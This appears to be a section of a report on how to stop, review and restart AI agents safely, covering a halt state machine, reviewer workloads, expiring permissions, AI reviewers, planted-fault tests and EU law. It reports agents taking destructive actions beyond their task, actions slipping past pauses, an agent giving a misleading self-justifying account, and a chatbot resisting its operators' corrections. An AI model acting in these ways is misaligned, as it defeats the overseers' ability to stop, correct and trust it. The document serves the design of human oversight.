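Engineers often write such a procedure as a *state machine*, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The table shows a proposed state machine for a stopped agent. It combines the latch and separate reset of a process plant with the nuclear industry's review of causes, but nobody has tested the combination.

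| Move | Who or what triggers it | Evidence needed | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running → halted | The monitor, any user, or a failure of the monitor | A warning signal is enough | The agent stops anyway |
| Halted → under review | A reviewer who does not own the task | Outside logs show that the agent's actions have ceased | The agent stays halted, and the system pages a deputy |
| Under review → cleared | The reviewer, plus a second approver after a severe halt | A verified cause, a list of what the agent did, and a safe place to resume | The agent stays halted, and the task ends after a day |
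| Cleared → running with reduced permissions | The task's owner, by a separate start command | The conditions for clearance still hold | The clearance expires after an hour, and the case returns to review |
| Reduced → full permissions | The reviewer | The agent has got past the step that caused the halt without another one | The restrictions stay |
| Any stopped state → ended | The reviewer, the owner or an expired deadline | None | Staff keep the records |

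In the earlier example, an agent moves customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. The monitor halts the agent for deleting records it has not copied. An engineer from another team compares the two databases and finds 40 records missing because the agent had mistaken a failed copy for a successful one. The engineer restores the records from a backup and clears the agent to continue copying but not to delete anything, and the owner restarts it. Once every copy matches its original, the engineer gives the agent back its permission to delete.

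If people do nothing, the agent stays stopped or restricted. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a pause with the opposite default, in which the agent resumes when a condition is met or an optional time limit runs out. That may be acceptable for a brief automatic check of one action. After a halt for suspected harm, it would let the agent resume just because no reviewer had responded.

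Keeping an agent stopped can also do damage, just as the hard stop in the hospital trial delayed drugs that patients needed. The deputy's first job is therefore to find out whether someone must finish urgent work by hand. The hour and the day in the table are guesses, and a company should adjust them to how long its tasks can safely wait.

### Checking that the agent has really stopped

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop functions of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. Five can pause to ask for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back that action but let another action from the same step go ahead. Khan also found that some actions finished after a cancellation, and some ran twice when an agent resumed.

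In tests with live models, an action got through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. The risk in everyday use may be lower, but a reviewer can't assume that a paused agent has done nothing since the pause.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends building shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning loop. Khan's gate works only if the agent has no other route to the outside world, which engineers have to check for each tool they give it.

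Coverage can also depend on how a developer connects to a model. OpenAI can automatically stop conversations when its system can follow their context across requests. For some other requests it only sends an alert, and this monitoring doesn't cover requests made through its Chat Completions interface. Before relying on the halt, a company should test it on each connection it uses.

### How many reviewers the procedure needs

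Suppose a company runs 2,000 agent sessions a day, and two of them (0.1 percent) are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions, and each review takes 20 minutes.

| False-positive rate | Halts a day | Halts with a real danger | Reviewer-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 22 | 8% | about 7 |
| 5% | about 102 | 2% | about 34 |

Both monitors catch the same number of harmful sessions, so the extra 27 hours are all spent on false alarms. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs two people at the lower rate and six at the higher one.

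If a team has time for only 22 reviews but gets 102 halts, it would have just over four minutes for each. Nobody can reconstruct a long task in four minutes, so even conscientious reviewers would approve restarts without properly checking them. The company should work out how many halts its staff can review properly, then improve the monitor or run fewer sessions until halts stay within that limit.

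### Recording a cause and limiting resets

The system should block a reset until the reviewer has recorded a cause that someone else can check. Doctors who must give a reason for overriding an alert often pick one just to get past it. A better form would require the reviewer to state which action set off the halt, which log entry shows this, and what will prevent a repeat. Finding those answers will take most of the 20 minutes.

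"Cause unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, as in a nuclear plant's post-trip review, and should send the case to someone more senior.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to determining the root cause, scope and impact of a safety incident and then addressing the causes. It sets no conditions for resuming the affected work, so OpenAI could restart that work before finishing the investigation and still comply with the framework.

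A limit on resets is useful because a real fault can be much more likely after a second halt, as in the furnace example. One reset per reviewer is a sensible limit. If the same task halts again, a different person should examine it, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's explanation.

Ending the task automatically at the second halt would be too strict, because a harmless cause, such as a company server that the monitor doesn't recognise, can also recur. The system should count halts for each task, since a user could otherwise avoid the limit by opening a new conversation.

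### What a second approver adds

The most direct evidence on second approvers comes from hospitals that require two nurses to verify certain medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses follow such rules. In one study, nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks, but only about 1 percent of those were independent. Checks in which the second nurse already knew the first one's answer brought no significant benefit.

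Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found three good studies of double-checking, only one of which linked the practice to fewer errors. Each nurse may rely on the other to catch a mistake, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

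The benefit of having a second reviewer approve an agent's restart depends almost entirely on whether the two judge independently. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of real faults, two who judge separately would both miss only 4 percent. A second reviewer who just endorses the first's decision would leave the miss rate at 20 percent and double the hours the company pays for. Real pairs would fall somewhere in between, because both reviewers read the same logs and may overlook the same clue.

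Requiring a second approver for every halt would add about 7 hours of work a day at the lower false-positive rate and 34 at the higher one. It makes more sense to require one only after severe halts, and to hide the first approver's verdict until the second has recorded their own. The second approver also shouldn't report to whoever is waiting for the agent's work.

### Minimum waits and severity tiers

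A mandatory wait before the reset button works is easy to add, but it does not repair a faulty agent. It may not make reviewers more careful either, since forced delays did not stop people from missing rare targets in visual searches.

Waiting a few minutes before a restart is useful because some actions finish after a cancellation, as Khan found, and a reviewer who checks the logs immediately could miss them. With 22 halts a day, a five-minute wait would leave agents idle for less than two hours a day in total.

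Sorting halts by severity would save far more time. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to provide a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down to isolating or terminating it, and asks the companies deploying agents to match the response to the severity of the problem. A halt could count as minor if the agent could only have made reversible changes in its own workspace. The task's owner could then review it, as an exception to the table. A halt would count as severe if the agent might have touched live data, money or another organisation.

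Suppose 80 percent of the 102 daily halts are minor and take the owner five minutes each, while two people spend 20 minutes on each of the others. The reviewers' workload then falls from 34 hours a day to about 14, and the owners spend about 7 hours in total.

Owners want their tasks finished, so they may give little scrutiny to a severe halt that was graded too low. The grade should therefore depend on what the action could have done. By that rule, the destructive command that OpenAI rated low severity because it timed out would have counted as severe.

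### Permissions that expire

Sometimes the monitor wrongly blocks an action, and the reviewer has to let the agent take it. This permission is a bypass, and it should expire automatically. The old switches at Esso's Rotterdam refinery show the risk of letting people choose a bypass with no time limit.

An agent may take hundreds of actions in five minutes, so it is safer to permit a named action on a named target a fixed number of times than to permit the agent to act for a set period. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, conclude from their tests that a permission to resume must also constrain the action that follows. Otherwise, the agent could resume from a good starting point and then do something that nobody approved.

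Narrow permissions will interrupt long tasks more often. Many Claude Code users responded to frequent prompts by approving whole classes of commands in advance, and users of the kill switch may do the same. Renewing a justified permission should therefore take less effort than switching the monitor off.

### Undoing earlier actions

An agent's last saved state may be a bad place to resume, because it can contain the error that caused the halt. Zhang and Liu recommend that the agent not continue automatically unless someone explicitly selects a starting point that the evidence supports. In their tests on file tasks, an agent could restore its saved work accurately and finish the job from a starting point the rules had disallowed, so a successful result is weak evidence that the restart was sound.

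In the database example, the reviewer should go back to the last record that both databases confirm. The reviewer also has to make sure the agent will not repeat completed work, such as sending a payment or an email twice. Khan's gate recognises and blocks repeated actions to prevent this.

Undoing an agent's actions takes skilled staff and can cause further harm. For example, restoring yesterday's backup would recover lost records but erase every legitimate change customers had made since. If an action can't be undone, such as sending an email that contains private data, the reviewer should record who will warn the people affected. The agent can restart once that person has accepted the job, even if the consequences take weeks to resolve.

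### An AI reviewer beside a person or in place of one

AI reviewers could save the most staff time. In one study, Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than paid testers did, but the study covered approvals, not restarts.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 percent across those attacks and others Apollo had kept back. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

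Suppose an AI reviewer examines the 102 daily halts first. It releases 90 percent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10 percent of the dangerous agents. People would then review only about 12 halts a day, which would take 4 hours instead of 34. But the AI reviewer would release a harmful session about once every six days. As with a second monitor, the reviewer would save less time if it used the same model as the first monitor.

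Letting an AI reviewer approve restarts on its own may be acceptable for minor halts, but not for an agent that can move money or delete live data. For severe halts, the AI reviewer could assemble a timeline that links each statement to the log entry behind it, and a person would decide whether to restart the agent. People may rely too heavily on the AI reviewer's recommendation, so the software should show it only after they have recorded their own view. The AI reviewer could safely be allowed to keep any agent stopped, since a person can later restart an agent that it kept stopped by mistake.

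### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A company can test whether its reviewers catch faults by planting some. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds stored images of weapons or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and airports use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

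Planted targets may also help people find real ones. In an experiment reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for rare letters on a screen. They found 75.6 percent of the real targets with extra targets mixed in and 68.0 percent without them, and gave no more false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the extra targets helped more by making targets seem common than through feedback.

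But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, 160 students looked for two different letters. When the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. A company that plants only wrongly deleted files will probably not make its reviewers better at noticing leaked data, so it should vary the faults. It should also draw them from real incidents to keep them realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some of the airport images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

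The test can use a copy of an earlier session with a fault inserted, so approving it does not restart anything. Two tests a day would take 40 minutes. At the lower false-positive rate, they would also raise the share of reviews that contain a fault from 8 to 16 percent.

Small numbers of tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer refuses 16 of 20 planted faults, their true refusal rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent, so the results are better for judging a team over several months than for ranking individuals. Some of the planted sessions should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

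### Measuring the quality of resets

An approval rate is not very informative when most halts are false alarms. The table lists four measures that are more useful and gives an innocent explanation for each warning sign.

| Measure | Possible sign of rubber-stamping | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reset | Reviewers clear long tasks within a minute or two | They have just investigated the same harmless cause |
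| Share of resets with a verified cause | An auditor often cannot confirm the recorded cause | The logs are incomplete |
| Repeat trips | Tasks keep halting for the reason that reviewers said they had fixed | The monitor keeps making the same mistake |
| Refusals of planted faults | Reviewers clear most of the faulty sessions | The faults are unrealistically hard to find |

Reset speed and the share of planted faults refused are much more informative together. A team that resets agents quickly but refuses nearly all the planted faults is probably just skilled. A quick team that misses most of them is almost certainly approving resets without properly reviewing them, provided that a careful reader could have found the faults.

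The share of verified causes needs an audit, because people can fill in the form without verifying the cause. Re-examining one randomly chosen reset each working day would take about 20 minutes and give the company about 250 checked cases a year.

Companies should avoid setting a target for review time, because a reviewer who has to spend at least ten minutes on each case can leave the page open and do something else. Checking whether reviewers catch planted faults is harder to game, as long as they can't tell which faults were planted.

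### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in recruitment, education or migration. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not require anyone to measure whether overseers resist that bias. A company could probably comply by providing good instructions and training, even if its reviewers approved nearly everything.

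Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article has no requirement for restarting a stopped system.

These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates:

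- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Systems already on the market by then are covered by the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many ordinary coding agents will probably never count as high-risk.

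Machines are an exception. The amending law removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 14, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Those rules, available on EUR-Lex, already cover restarts: releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. An AI system that controls a factory robot will therefore be subject to a legal restart rule, while an agent that controls a company's databases may not be.

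*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, examines 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop, and none fully explains when operation may resume. The EU AI Act leaves stopping a running system to the company that uses it and its human overseer, and gives no public authority the power to use the stop control itself.

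Perez describes one restart that did depend on evidence. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a classifier to block a known way around the models' safeguards. Because the government never published the order, outsiders can't tell what evidence it would have accepted, and a company that receives a similar order has no rule to follow.

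### Where the analogies fail

After a restart, an agent can do more damage than most machines before it halts again. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have disrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier caught the commands before they ran, but a monitor that reviews actions afterwards might have been too late. Restarting an agent to see whether it halts again is therefore riskier than doing the same with most machines, and limiting what it can do matters more than it would for a furnace.

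Companies also run many copies of the same agent. If a faulty update halted 500 copies in an hour, separate 20-minute reviews would take about 167 hours. Reviewers would have to treat the halts as one event with one cause, and a mistaken clearance would then release all 500. The company should restart a few copies first and wait before releasing the rest. It should also check the copies that did not halt, because they may have the same fault.

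To test a theory of what went wrong, engineers can replay a copy of the halted session many times in an isolated environment, with and without a proposed fix, at no risk to anyone outside it. Refinery engineers can't repeat a furnace explosion this way.

The biggest difference from restarting industrial equipment is that the reviewer may depend on the agent's own explanation. A faulty pressure gauge only gives a wrong number, but an agent can write a convincing account of why its actions were justified. It may do this without intending to deceive, because it has misunderstood what happened. Reviewers should read logs that the agent cannot edit before they read its account. AI reviewers should do the same, since the agent's account could influence them too.

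Open resistance to being stopped still seems rare. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found such resistance in two of them. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, a chatbot resisted its operators' first corrections. But only about a tenth of the incidents involved agentic systems, and the database could not include cases where an agent misled its reviewer and nobody noticed.
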